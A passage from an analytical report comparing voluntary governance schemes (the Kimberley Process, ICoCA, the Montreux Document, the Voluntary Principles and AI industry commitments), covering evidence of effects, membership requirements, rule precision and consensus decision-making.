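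The gold test is more reassuring. People dig gold from African riverbeds in much the same way as diamonds, but the Kimberley Process does not cover gold. If something else had reduced fighting in areas of small-scale mining after 2002, there should have been fewer battles around gold too. Binzel and colleagues looked at 4,405 grid squares suitable for river gold, 485 of which were also suitable for diamonds, and found no change in battles relative to other squares either before or after the scheme began. A general change in small-scale mining is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not exclude causes specific to diamond areas, such as the end of a war that diamonds had financed.

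Rebels who lost their diamond income might also have gone to fight elsewhere. Violence would then rise in the comparison squares, and the method would count this as a success. There is little sign of such a move in the early years, since battles in those squares became slightly rarer in 2002–2005. The estimate could instead be too low. An earlier version of *This Mine is Mine!*, a study of mining and conflict by Nicolas Berman and others, showed that when an armed group seizes a mining area, local violence tends to spread. Rebels who cannot sell diamonds may therefore fight less everywhere, including in the comparison squares.

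### What the estimate gives credit to

The regression cannot separate the effect of the certificates from the effects of everything else that happened to river diamonds at about the same time, including the new national laws, the refusal to trade with outsiders, the NGOs' pressure on the industry, and United Nations restrictions on diamonds from Angola and, from 2000, Sierra Leone. $\beta$ measures their combined effect on diamond areas after 2001.

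The scheme had no headquarters, staff or budget. Binzel and colleagues cite work by Nina Engwicht on Sierra Leone, which suggests that strict enforcement may matter less than whether a government can keep rebels' diamonds out of the legal market, formally or informally. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that governments can reduce fighting by closing a market together, but poor evidence that any single feature of the scheme, such as certification or peer review, made the difference.

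The outcome is also narrow, since it counts only battles between armed groups. This fits the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, which covers only stones that fund rebellion, but it leaves out soldiers shooting unarmed diggers, as happened in Zimbabwe. Using the number of deaths as the outcome gives a similar pattern, but about 97% of the yearly observations have no deaths, so this measure adds little to the information on whether a square had any fighting.

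### Other studies of diamonds and conflict

Two earlier studies reached different answers. Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of *This Mine is Mine!*, combined data on 14 minerals with conflict events across Africa from 1997 to 2010, and estimated that rising mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence. According to Binzel and colleagues, they found no substantial effect of the Kimberley Process. This is weak evidence against the scheme, because they studied industrial mines, whereas rebels mostly took diamonds from rivers, and relied on prices, which are hard to determine for diamonds since the stones vary so much in quality.

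According to Binzel and colleagues, Ian Heffernan (2016) found that the scheme did reduce conflict. He compared countries that have river diamonds with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other countries. The method suits a question about whole countries, but there are only a few diamond producers, so one war can sway the result. The grid study has far more observations, but they aren't all independent, because a single war can spread over many squares.

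Studies of a related American rule disagree about whether it reduced conflict. Since 2014, the rule has required companies listed in the United States to disclose whether certain minerals in their products come from the Congo region. Baik and co-authors (2022) found less conflict in the areas the rule covered, but other researchers found no overall effect, or more violence. Restricting trade in a mineral does not reliably bring peace, so it would be unwise to generalise from the diamond result alone.

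If the Kimberley Process works as intended, it should reduce diamond exports from countries at war before it reduces the fighting. Borsky and Leiter (2021), in *International Trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, found that trade in rough diamonds rose when both the exporting and the importing country took part. The 2022 version, published under the same title in *World Development*, adds that when only one of the two took part, the scheme strengthened the trade barriers created by war, and exports from countries with internal conflicts fell. Poor exporters gained as much from joint membership as rich ones, and small traders as much as the big hubs.

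This is consistent with the idea that the scheme reduced rebels' income, but the study compares members with non-members, so self-selection is again a problem. Countries that expected to sell more diamonds had more reason to join. Official figures also miss smuggled stones, so if traders began to declare diamonds they had once smuggled, recorded trade would rise even if the actual trade did not.

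Some diamonds were also traded in breach of the rules. Global Witness' *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process* used United Nations trade statistics to identify $10.2 million of possibly illegal trade between participants and countries outside the scheme. That is less than a thousandth of the value of a typical year's output, but the method can detect only trade reported to customs. IPIS, a Belgian research institute, says conflict diamonds still entered global supply chains, citing its own work on the Central African Republic. Such smuggling is compatible with a fall in battles, because rebels who have to sell through smugglers at a discount earn less.

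### Private security companies and civilian deaths

No study of private security matches the diamond research. The Small Arms Survey (2011) described the available information on how companies used their weapons as anecdotal, and noted that their conduct was hard to track over time or to compare with that of state forces.

The most relevant statistical work is Penel and Petersohn's *Commercial Military Actors and Civilian Victimization*. They collected data on contracts for armed force in countries that had a civil war at some point between 1980 and 2016. They matched these with counts of civilians whom governments or organised armed groups had deliberately killed, using cases with at least 25 deaths in a year. The counts include deaths regardless of who did the killing, so they cannot show what the contractors themselves did.

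Penel and Petersohn report that civilian deaths were 72% lower where governments involved in the Montreux process hired armed contractors. Their model has two terms for such governments. The first has a coefficient of 0.9 and applies in every year, which corresponds to about 2.5 times as many deaths as elsewhere (e^0.9 = 2.46). The second, −1.31, applies only after 2005 and on its own gives a fall of 73%, close to the published figure. But both terms apply after 2005, and they add up to −0.41, which means deaths were about a third lower than in places where none of these governments was hiring (e^−0.41 = 0.66).

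Even the smaller figure is weak evidence of the Montreux Document's effect, because the document did not exist until 2008 and Penel and Petersohn count its founding states as committed from 2005. They chose the earlier date because they assume that governments preparing to sign already meant to behave well. They use membership as a sign of a government's attitude to international rules, so self-selection is a deliberate part of their argument. The model also has no equivalent of the $\phi_t$ term in the diamond regression. If fewer civilians were being killed everywhere after 2005, some of that fall would look like an effect of Montreux.

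Countries with private security companies had fewer civilian deaths, but so did countries with mercenaries. The article reports reductions of 44% and 39%, although its own formula gives 56% and 61%. Mercenaries seem unlikely to protect civilians so well. Perhaps clients prefer to hire where mass killing is already less likely. Deaths were 66% higher where rebels were the clients, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared deaths with the previous year's contracts.

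Penel and Petersohn also describe earlier research on Iraq that examines company conduct more directly. Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski found that companies belonging to a professional association committed fewer human rights violations. Using US Army field reports, Petersohn found that contractors caused no more civilian casualties on average than regular forces. The association result is the nearest thing here to evidence for an industry code, but careful companies may have been more likely to join. None of this work can assess ICoCA, which opened in 2013, because Penel and Petersohn's data stop in 2011 and the Iraq studies they cite on company conduct mostly cover the years of the American occupation.

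Later case research documents harm but does not measure a trend. CIVIC (2022), an organisation concerned with civilians in conflict, examined alleged abuses by contractors in the Central African Republic, Libya and Mozambique, and the earlier record in Iraq. Such cases are evidence about outcomes, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without figures for how many contractors were working and where. They also tend to concern the part of the industry least likely to join a code. ICoCA's *PMSCs excessive use of force and civilian victimisation* makes a similar distinction between legitimate and illegitimate parts of the market, and discusses the brutality of the Russian group Wagner. The distinction is reasonable, but ICoCA has an interest in separating its members from such groups.

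### Five years of the Montreux Document

The main review of the Montreux Document, Buckland and Burdzy's *Progress and Opportunities, Five Years On*, measures process. In 2013 it looked at what participating states had done to carry out the document's good practices. The Swiss government, which had launched the document with the Red Cross, paid for the review and sent a questionnaire to all 48 states and two international organisations that supported the document. Sixteen states filled it in and four more sent general statements, so three fifths of the participants did not answer. Buckland and Burdzy filled the gaps with their own research, with help from the University of Denver.

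They found six weaknesses:

- Laws were unclear about what security companies may do. The United States, for example, barred them from "inherently governmental" work, a phrase that left a good deal open.
- Laws often did not clearly apply to companies working abroad.
- Licensing offices lacked staff and money.
- Licences and contracts set low standards, and many states had no minimum training requirements or did not enforce them.
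- States did not check systematically whether companies kept to their terms.
- Victims had trouble getting a case into court.

Most participants regulated companies reasonably well at home, according to Buckland and Burdzy, but had trouble regulating them abroad, where the document was most needed.

The existence of a national law is also weak evidence that the document had any influence, because many of the laws in the review were older than the document. A state could therefore score well without changing anything. An independent report from American University, *Montreux Five Years On*, came to a similar view the same year. Novact's *States face challenges in meeting their commitments to protect Human Rights* (2013) describes the report's verdict on legal compliance and good practice as "mixed", with some states doing well in some areas and others lagging. The university's Initiative for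 Human Rights in Business, in its *Shadow Report Launch* (2013), stressed the "significant and ongoing challenges" that remained.

Neither review counted abuses before and after 2008, so they cannot help show whether ICoCA, with its audits and complaints committee, achieves more than Montreux, which has neither.

### The Voluntary Principles at mines and oilfields

Most evidence on the Voluntary Principles also describes process, and much of it comes from the scheme or its members. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Overview of Company Efforts to Implement Voluntary Principles*, which summarises a review of company practice, reports that companies wrote the Principles into private security contracts, agreements with governments and risk assessments. The UK Government (2025) likewise reports on its work to promote and implement them. Contract clauses may well restrain guards, but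 evidence that companies adopted them does not show whether guards behaved differently.

Fafo, a Norwegian research institute, took on the more useful question of what impact the Voluntary Principles had. Its project page, *Assessing the Impacts of the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, lists the Principles as the client and the work as completed, but reports no results. Freeman credits the Principles with saving lives, but in the extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *On the 20th anniversary, Bennett Freeman presents his reflections*, he finds it "difficult to gauge" how far they improved respect for other rights, including indigenous peoples' rights and freedom of assembly.

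The strongest evidence of failure comes from Nigeria. EarthRights International, a legal campaign group, surveyed people in oil-producing communities and interviewed company staff, NGOs and officials for *Assessing and Improving the Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights*. The group concluded that the Principles were "largely a failure in Nigeria". Security forces were still committing grave abuses in connection with oil operations, including those of Chevron and Shell, both members. People in several communities felt too intimidated to raise security questions with the companies, although companies should consult communities regularly under the Principles.

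EarthRights International also suggests how a company can do well on process measures while the violence continues. Companies and governments concentrated on high-level policy, training employees and officials and reporting on how the policy was spreading through the company. They paid much less attention to the daily dealings between company staff, soldiers and villagers, where the violence started. An outsider who checked policies at headquarters could have found the company in good order and learned little about what was happening at its wells.

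The Nigerian research measures an outcome, but it relies on reports from people living near the sites. It has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether abuses would have been worse without the Principles, or whether they were worse at companies that never joined. EarthRights International deliberately chose a hard case, reasoning that if the Principles worked in the Niger Delta, they could work almost anywhere. Failure there does not imply failure everywhere, and the group thought the record in Colombia was better, partly because the American and Colombian governments were actively involved.

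Freeman judged the Principles by fatal incidents involving member companies around the world, while EarthRights International judged them by conditions in one very violent region. Both could be right about the cases they describe. Settling the question would require counting shootings and other abuses at the same sites before and after their owners joined, and at similar sites whose owners did not join. EarthRights International recommended part of this when it asked members to collect data on performance on the ground.

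## Who joins, and what joining requires

A code's entry requirements partly determine how much its members differed from other companies before joining. If a code requires nothing to join, careful and careless companies will both sign. Demanding entry requirements will reduce membership, and the companies that stay out may be the ones most in need of supervision.

### Codes as clubs

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analyse voluntary codes as clubs in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). In economics, a club good is something many people can use at once but its owners can deny to outsiders, such as a private swimming pool. In a voluntary code, the club good is a shared reputation. Members bear the expense of behaving better than the law requires, and clients, regulators and neighbours treat them better in return.

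The club's designers must decide how much to demand of members and how strictly to check compliance. Heavy demands make the club's reputation more valuable but discourage companies from joining. Weak checks let members enjoy the reputation without doing the work, which makes the club prone to adverse selection, meaning that it attracts companies that want to do this.

Studies of environmental codes fit this account fairly well. Potoski and Prakash found that American plants certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, complied better with air pollution law than similar uncertified plants. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which then had neither outside audits nor explicit penalties. They found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly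 than non-members.

In an invented example, security companies are deciding whether to join a code that requires audits. Fees, audits and paperwork cost each member $50,000 a year. A careless company would have to spend another $250,000 on vetting and training to pass. Some clients prefer members, so joining would bring a large company $150,000 a year in extra profit and a small one $30,000.

| Company | Extra profit from membership | Cost of membership | Net gain |
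|---|---|---|---|
| Large and careful | $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Large and careless | $150,000 | $300,000 | −$150,000 |
| Small and careful | $30,000 | $50,000 | −$20,000 |

Only large, careful companies join. The code keeps out careless companies, as its designers intended, but also careful ones too small to recover the cost.

If nobody checks, careful members still spend $50,000 a year keeping their promises, while careless ones sign and spend nothing. Clients can't tell them apart, so they value membership according to the average member. If a share *p* of the members is careful, membership brings a large company $150,000 × *p*. At *p* = 0.4 this is $60,000, which leaves a careful company $10,000 better off and a careless one $60,000 better off. Once *p* falls below one third, careful companies lose money and leave, which lowers *p* further, while careless ones have no reason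 to leave until membership is worth nothing.

### From 700 signatures to 177 companies

More than 700 security companies signed the International Code when signing was free and nobody enforced the code, according to the Stimson Center. Far fewer joined ICoCA, which introduced fees, monitoring and certification. ICoCA's *Oversight Mechanism for Private Security Service Providers Begins Operations* (2013) reports that representatives of 135 companies, governments and human rights organisations attended its launch. Even if all 135 had been companies, that would be less than a fifth of the signatories. *A step too far* (Kinsey and Mayer, 2022) puts the highest number of member companies at 115, and counts 66, plus 32 affiliates, by December 2021.

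A company that wants certification first hires an outside certifier to examine it against one of three standards. ICoCA's *Certification* lists them as PSC.1, an American standard for security on land; ISO 18788, an international standard for the same work; and ISO 28007, for security at sea. ICoCA then does its own review of the company's policies and procedures. The company must also publicly declare that it will follow the Code and accept monitoring and complaints.

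ICoCA originally meant certification to be the only way to join. An early version of its *Articles of Association* made companies eligible once they were certified, with a temporary exception that was to end on a date chosen at the 2016 annual meeting. In 2017 the members relaxed the rule. ICoCA's *Amendment to AoA Transitional Membership Explanatory note* (2020) describes a new "transitional" category, which gave companies two years to obtain certification while they took part in everything else. By October 2020 the limit was three years, according to ICoCA's *Factsheet for Private Security Companies* (2020).

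NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, entered this way. ICoCA (2024) issued its certificate in August 2024, based on a successful evaluation of the company's policies and procedures and its commitment to obtain full certification before the end of 2026. At entry, ICoCA therefore assessed what the company had written down, and the outside audit was to come later.

Affiliates have no vote and never have to obtain independent certification. They must still follow the Code, send ICoCA a self-assessment every year, pay an application fee and annual dues, and accept remote and field monitoring. People can also file complaints against them.

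The two latest annual reports give these numbers for the start of November:

| Tier | What a company shows | Vote | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | An outside certificate, and policies that pass ICoCA's own check | Yes | 67 | 85 |
| Transitional | Policies that pass ICoCA's check, and a promise to obtain certification by a set date | Yes | 17 | 22 |
| Affiliate | A commitment to follow the Code and improve | No | 73 | 70 |
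| Total | | | 157 | 177 |

The earlier figures come from ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) and the later ones from its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). The total grew by a healthy 13% in the year, though this was slower than the nearly 18% a year since 2022 that the association's leaders cite in their foreword.

The rise in the share of certified companies, from 43% to 48%, is more encouraging than the growth in membership. Only eleven of the newly certified companies had joined during the year, so at least seven others must have moved up from a lower tier. Some companies therefore do use the easier tiers as a route to certification. But certified and transitional members together numbered 107, still below the peak of 115 that Kinsey and Mayer report. That peak may include companies from the early years, when membership did not yet depend on a certificate.

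### Were weak companies screened out, or did most of the industry escape?

ICoCA's supporters could argue that the drop from 700 shows the checks working, because companies that had signed for the publicity lost interest when they had to pay dues, show their policies and let monitors in, like the careless company in the example. The drop may also mean that most of the industry carried on without oversight. Kinsey and Mayer counted 27 armed conflicts in early 2022, at least 19 of which involved armed contractors. Yemen's government recognised 35 domestic companies that met the Code's definition of a security company, and none belonged to ICoCA.

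Both explanations are probably true of some companies, but nobody has published the figures needed to say how many. Those figures are the original signatories' incident records, broken down by whether they joined ICoCA. Some of the 700 have presumably closed or merged since 2010. Others may have been careful companies that could not recover the cost. ICoCA bases its annual dues on revenue, which helps small companies, but they still have to pay for the outside audit.

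Where member companies operate suggests that demand from clients matters a good deal. More of them operate in Iraq than in any other country, and ICoCA reports that most of the larger private security companies there have joined. The American, British and Swiss governments and the United Nations are among the clients that require or prefer a link with ICoCA when awarding contracts. A company guarding a local warehouse for a client who has never heard of the Code has much less to gain from joining, however well it trains its guards. The drop from 700 is therefore better evidence of what clients would pay for than of which companies were dangerous.

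A club that depends on dues also has a reason to make membership more attractive. In December 2021 ICoCA's members voted to widen the range of services the Code covers. According to Kinsey and Mayer, its executive director had said the aim was to increase membership and revenue. They feared the change would draw attention away from armed guards in war zones and lend respectability to companies that take part in combat. Coverage has since improved in some of the places they worried about, with companies from Yemen, Somalia and South Sudan among the 34 that joined in 2024–25.

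Governments have been more reluctant than companies to join. Kinsey and Mayer found that only seven of the 58 states supporting the Montreux Document had joined ICoCA, none of them a developing country. Uruguay has since become the eighth. Both annual reports list one of the four government seats on the board as vacant. Civil society groups join free, but must have a record of promoting human rights or the rule of law and be independent of the other two pillars. Sixty were members in late 2025.

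### Two to five years to join the Voluntary Principles

The Voluntary Principles began admitting more members before participants had agreed on what to require of them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Security, human rights and business* describes a plenary that opened participation to more companies, NGOs and host governments. It presents this as a chance to bring in large state-controlled oil companies such as Petrobras, Pertamina, Sinopec and PetroChina. The NGOs, however, expressed "deep disappointment" that the plenary had failed to agree on governance and accountability criteria. A later plenary adopted minimum requirements and clearer admission procedures, according to the Centre's *Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights Plenary adopts Formal Participation Criteria*.

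Even then, applicants mainly had to make promises. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Framework for the Admission of New Companies* (2022), an applicant committed itself to implementing the Principles and recognised a responsibility to respect human rights. The application form had questions about its policies, its past problems and what it hoped to gain, but the criteria set no minimum standard for the answers. The Initiative's *New Process for the Admission of Companies into the VPI* (2025) made the requirements stricter. Applicants now have to summarise the security and human rights risks at their high-risk operations, and show their commitment through steps such as training, policy changes and adequate spending.

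The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Engaged Corporate Membership Process* (2026) and the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Categories of Membership* set out the current route for a company:

1. It applies in one of two windows a year. The Board consults the members, may ask for more information, and usually takes several months to decide.
2. If the Board agrees, the company becomes an "engaged" member, which pays half the normal fee and cannot vote.
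3. Normally within a year, it gives a presentation of up to two hours on its operations, policies and problems. All members may attend and ask questions, and two of them, at least one from another pillar, act as reviewers.
4. The secretariat turns members' recommendations into a plan with specific actions, which the Board approves. The company typically has nine to twelve months to carry them out, with a check-in after six.
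5. It reports in writing and answers questions by videoconference, and the Board then votes on full membership.

The whole process takes two to five years, longer than in any other scheme here. The introductory presentation can last two hours, while the talk that a full member gives later lasts 20 minutes. But the members judge the company mostly on what it says about itself. The Board may visit a mine or oilfield if the company invites it, but a visit is not required for entry.

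The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Who we are* lists as members 33 companies, four of them still engaged members, along with 10 governments and 26 NGOs. The Initiative says it has over 80 members, apparently because it counts observers such as the Red Cross. BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Rio Tinto and Glencore belong, but Petrobras, Pertamina, Sinopec and PetroChina do not. The list is short for an industry with so many companies, and it leans towards large ones with famous names to protect. Freeman linked most later fatal incidents to smaller companies outside the scheme, which also benefit least from a shared reputation.

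### Why almost every diamond country joined

Under the Kimberley Process' *Admission of new Participants*, a government that wants to join must send a committee of existing participants a completed questionnaire and a draft of the legislation it will use to control rough diamonds. The committee can ask for amendments and request a review mission to the country. Once it is satisfied that the applicant will carry out the scheme in full, it recommends admission. The plenary then decides by consensus, so a single participant can keep an applicant out.

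The Kimberley Process has many members despite these requirements. webindia123's *Kimberley Process adopts four key decisions to strengthen global diamond trade governance* (2026) reports 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counted as one participant. They include all the major diamond producers, exporters and importers, according to the Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face*.

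Potoski and Prakash's theory helps to explain the difference from ICoCA. *The Kimberley Process*, by the Antwerp diamond industry's trade body, AWDC, notes that participants may legally trade rough diamonds only with one another. Membership therefore gives an exporting country access to almost all its lawful customers, and passing a new law is a small burden by comparison. A security company that stays out of ICoCA loses only some contracts.

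The disadvantage of near-complete coverage is that membership no longer distinguishes careful governments from careless ones. A state joins because it has diamonds to sell or polish, and it may enforce a good law poorly. Participants do meet some basic duties. All filed their trade and production statistics for 2025, and 51 of the 60 attended the plenary in New Delhi that ended on 4 December 2026.

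The Montreux Document has grown from 17 states to 59, by the Stimson Center's count in 2024. It has no entry test, so a state can join by sending a letter of support without showing that it has passed a law, set up a licensing office or inspected a single company. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what the state does about security companies, about as weak as a signature on the Code was in 2010.

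### What AI companies had to show

The Seoul commitments worked much the same way. The list grew from sixteen companies to twenty when 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined. None of the twenty had to show a safety framework, a test result or a security review to sign. Even so, DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, were not among them.

The Frontier Model Forum is more selective. It launched five days after the first White House commitments, and Ee and O'Brien noted at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that three of the seven signatories had not joined. The founders' announcement required new members to develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to the models' safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

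An outsider can check fairly easily whether a company develops frontier models. The strength of its commitment to safety is a matter of judgement, and the announcement named no standard, document or outside assessor to settle it. The Forum is an industry body, so the companies making that judgement compete with the applicant and may also want its support. The Voluntary Principles have a similar weakness, but governments and NGOs also question newcomers there. The later admission of Amazon and Meta shows that they build advanced models and that the founders were content to have them, but it is weak evidence about how safely they work.

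The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, differs from the other AI commitments because it is backed by a law, the EU's AI Act, which binds companies that offer such models in Europe whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that refuse must show it by other means. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

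When those legal duties took effect in August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and some small European companies far from the frontier. No Chinese developer was on the first list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

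A company joined by sending in a signed form, and the European Commission did not examine its models or safety procedures first. The Commission said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A small company with no highly capable model could accept the safety chapter without taking on any extra work.

A refusal to sign is not a much better guide to a company's conduct. Meta, which refused to sign the European code, had scored the same on the 2023 commitments as Amazon, which signed it. A year after refusing, Meta's chief executive signed the White House Accord. A security company that never joins ICoCA may have no outside body watching it, whereas Meta remained subject to the AI Act.

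None of these AI schemes examined an entrant's conduct before admitting it, and only the Forum set a condition about safety. The organisers in Seoul could easily have listed each company only once it had published its framework, much as ICoCA originally planned to admit companies only after certification. In March 2025 that list would have had twelve names instead of twenty. This test would have shown only that a document existed, but it would have given the other eight companies a reason to write one.

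## How exact the rules are, and who can change them

Nobody can show that a member broke a rule unless the rule is fairly exact. A simple test is whether two strangers with the same facts would agree on whether the member had complied. Suppose one security company tells its guards to "act with restraint" at checkpoints, and another forbids its guards to fire at a car unless someone inside is shooting. After a death, the first company and the victim's family could argue for years about whether the guard showed restraint, while at the second company a video might show whether the guard had followed the rule.

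Exact rules help careful members too, because a company can't prove it kept a vague promise. But a rule can be exact and still leave out most of the harm people care about. Members then have to change the rule, and some codes make this nearly impossible.

### Wording on force, detention and influence

ICoCA's current *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021) has separate paragraphs on force, detention and apprehending people. Companies must require their guards to take all reasonable steps to avoid force, and any force must be strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. Guards may fire at people only in self-defence or defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life.

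The rule on detention is more exact than the rule on force. A company may guard, transport or question detainees only if a state has specifically hired it to do so and its staff are trained in the relevant law. An outsider could check both conditions from a contract and a training record. It is harder to check whether a shot was "strictly necessary", because that depends on what the guard saw and reasonably believed, and honest people may disagree about that.

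The two standards for security on land, PSC.1 and ISO 18788, turn these paragraphs into requirements for managers, such as written rules on force, training and incident reports. This gives auditors something to examine, but it is largely what the company has on file rather than what a guard does at a checkpoint, which is the Code's concern, so a company with complete files can still employ a guard who shoots too soon.

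The Voluntary Principles are much looser, since they set no minimum for how much influence a company should use over soldiers. One company might telephone the local commander once and another might stop work until the unit leaves, and both could say they had complied. The drafters could still have specified exactly what the company itself must do, for example by requiring it to send the commander a written complaint within thirty days of a credible allegation.

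Kimberley's rules vary in exactness even within one document. Under the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), governments should publish import and export figures every quarter, within two months of the quarter's end, and require that original certificates stay accessible for at least three years. Anyone can check whether the figures were published on time. The same text calls for internal controls "designed to eliminate" conflict diamonds from shipments, but gives no measure of how good the controls must be. A government that published its figures on time but controlled its borders poorly would therefore look better on paper than it should.

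### What counts as a conflict diamond

All these controls target conflict diamonds, which the Kimberley Process defines as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance armed conflicts aimed at undermining legitimate governments. A stone counts only if the seller is a rebel or a rebel's ally, the money pays for armed conflict, and the conflict is against a legitimate government.

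Kimberley's definition of conflict diamonds fitted the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. It is exact enough to settle most cases, and it always excludes violence by governments. When Zimbabwe's armed forces killed diggers in the Marange fields in 2008, the diamonds did not meet the definition, however well witnesses had documented the killings.

The table applies the current definition to some typical cases, along with the two positions that governments took into the 2025 plenary.

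| Case | Current definition | African producers' proposal, 2025 | European Union's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels sell diamonds to fight their government | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A criminal network uses widespread violence against mining villages | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Soldiers or police use widespread violence against diggers | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
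| A government uses diamond revenue to invade a neighbour | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

### How one government can block a change

Kimberley's negotiators considered voting and failed to agree on it. *Paddles for Kimberley* (Smillie 2010) reproduces a working draft from August 2001 that would have let a majority decide if consensus failed, but required a larger majority for certain listed matters. The draft left the size of that larger majority blank. The final text requires consensus and adds only that if consensus proves impossible, "the Chair is to conduct consultations".

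The scheme's text did not define consensus. The word can mean general agreement, but some governments took it to mean unanimity, as in NATO, and that reading prevailed. To change the text, a participating government must send a written proposal to the chair at least ninety days before the plenary. The chair circulates the proposal and puts it on the agenda, where one objection is enough to block it. Industry and NGOs are observers, so they cannot formally propose or veto a change.

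The consensus rule favours those who want to keep things as they are. A government usually loses nothing by blocking a proposal, while those who want change must offer concessions to every possible objector. Smillie proposed that when consensus failed, most decisions should need a simple majority, and matters such as suspending a member should need 75%.

The consensus requirement did not prevent all change. In April 2003, four months after the scheme began, several governments had still not supplied their diamond laws. A special plenary agreed to set up a committee to examine every participant's legislation, which the original text did not include. Governments that had already passed their laws had an obvious interest in making the others do the same. The definition of conflict diamonds is harder to change because some participants would be voting to put their own armies under scrutiny.

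### Attempts to widen the definition, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 NGOs, the World Diamond Council and Canada proposed a broader definition of conflict diamonds at the Brussels plenary. According to IPIS, they wanted the scheme to cover systematic and widespread violence, forced labour, the worst forms of child labour and illicit payments to security forces. Other governments resisted strongly. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that the council's president thought a new definition was very close in 2019, but the New Delhi plenary failed to agree on one. It also reports that in 2022 his successor told delegates in Gaborone that failure was "not an option", but they did not reach agreement either.

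African producers changed the debate in May 2025 by proposing to add militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups to the definition of conflict diamonds. The plenary in Dubai that November discussed the proposal for five days. *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025), a report in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, names the opponents as the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine. They insisted that the definition also cover violence by states.

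The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, argued in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that diamond money must never fund conflict of any kind. Many delegates suspected that the EU had the narrower aim of getting Russian diamonds declared conflict diamonds because of the invasion of Ukraine. African governments objected that the words "state actors" threatened their sovereignty. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS and a member of the NGO coalition, told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition under which Russian stones were still certified as conflict-free.

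The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, complained that a "very small minority" had blocked a text supported by 30 countries, including every African government present. Of those 30 and the six named opponents, 83% were in favour, which would have met even Smillie's 75% threshold. But one of the opponents was the EU, which counts as one participant and has 27 member states, so the six represented 32 countries, slightly more than the supporters.

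A vote would also have adopted a definition that many NGOs disliked. Jaff Bamenjo, who then led their Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, thought that leaving out abuses by governments would lower standards. In its closing remarks, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), the coalition rejected the idea that one group was to blame and wrote that "vetoes came from all sides". The Western governments stopped the narrower proposal, and many others would not accept the broader one. So the 2003 definition survived, although nearly everyone who spoke had asked for a wider one.

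Majority voting might have broken the deadlock, but the Kimberley Process needs the big importing countries as members. If producers could outvote those countries on an issue they cared about this much, some importers might leave or add their own rules. Consensus is probably part of the reason almost every country in the diamond trade belongs.

The 2026 plenary, in New Delhi, also failed to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds. The World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for a decision there, without another review cycle. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the question was still unresolved when he gave his closing address on 4 December, and that he would take it up with Ghana, the next chair. Participants also could not agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds and Russia's war.

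The same meeting did reach consensus on four administrative matters, so governments can evidently still agree when no country's army or foreign policy is at stake. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) lists the four as a funding mechanism for the secretariat for 2027–2029, its 2027 budget, a procedure for years without a vice-chair, and Armenia's turn as chair in 2028.

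A wider definition might change less than its supporters hope. Governments would also have to agree by consensus that particular diamonds met it, and the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition expects that a government would veto any such finding.

### Seats and money

ICoCA's rules make it harder for one member to block everyone else. Its three pillars each hold four of the board's twelve seats, so none can pass a decision alone. Under the association's articles, changes to the Code also need support within each pillar, which keeps the companies from outvoting the few member governments. A single government could not stop an amendment, though a few acting together could.

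ICoCA's members have used these powers, for instance to widen the Code's coverage in 2021, whereas Kimberley has kept the same definition of conflict diamonds for more than twenty years. The power to amend a code doesn't guarantee good amendments, as Kinsey and Mayer's objections to the 2021 change suggest.

The companies have more financial weight than their equal share of seats suggests, because ICoCA depends on their dues. If a strict new rule drove out several large companies, ICoCA would lose part of the budget it needs to monitor the rest. The board can be aware of this even if no company threatens to leave.

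Money also limits who can chair Kimberley, because the chair has to host two international meetings a year, which some governments cannot afford or don't want to pay for. Even the United States had to ask sponsors for help when it was chair. Members also have to agree on the chair by consensus. Israel blocked a bid from Qatar for 2026, South Africa objected to another year under the Emirates, and the Dubai meeting ended without a chair for the following year, though India later took the job. The choice of chair matters for the rules because the chair runs the consultations when members disagree. Botswana provides the secretariat's offices and the Emirates host the website, so the scheme still depends partly on favours from its members.

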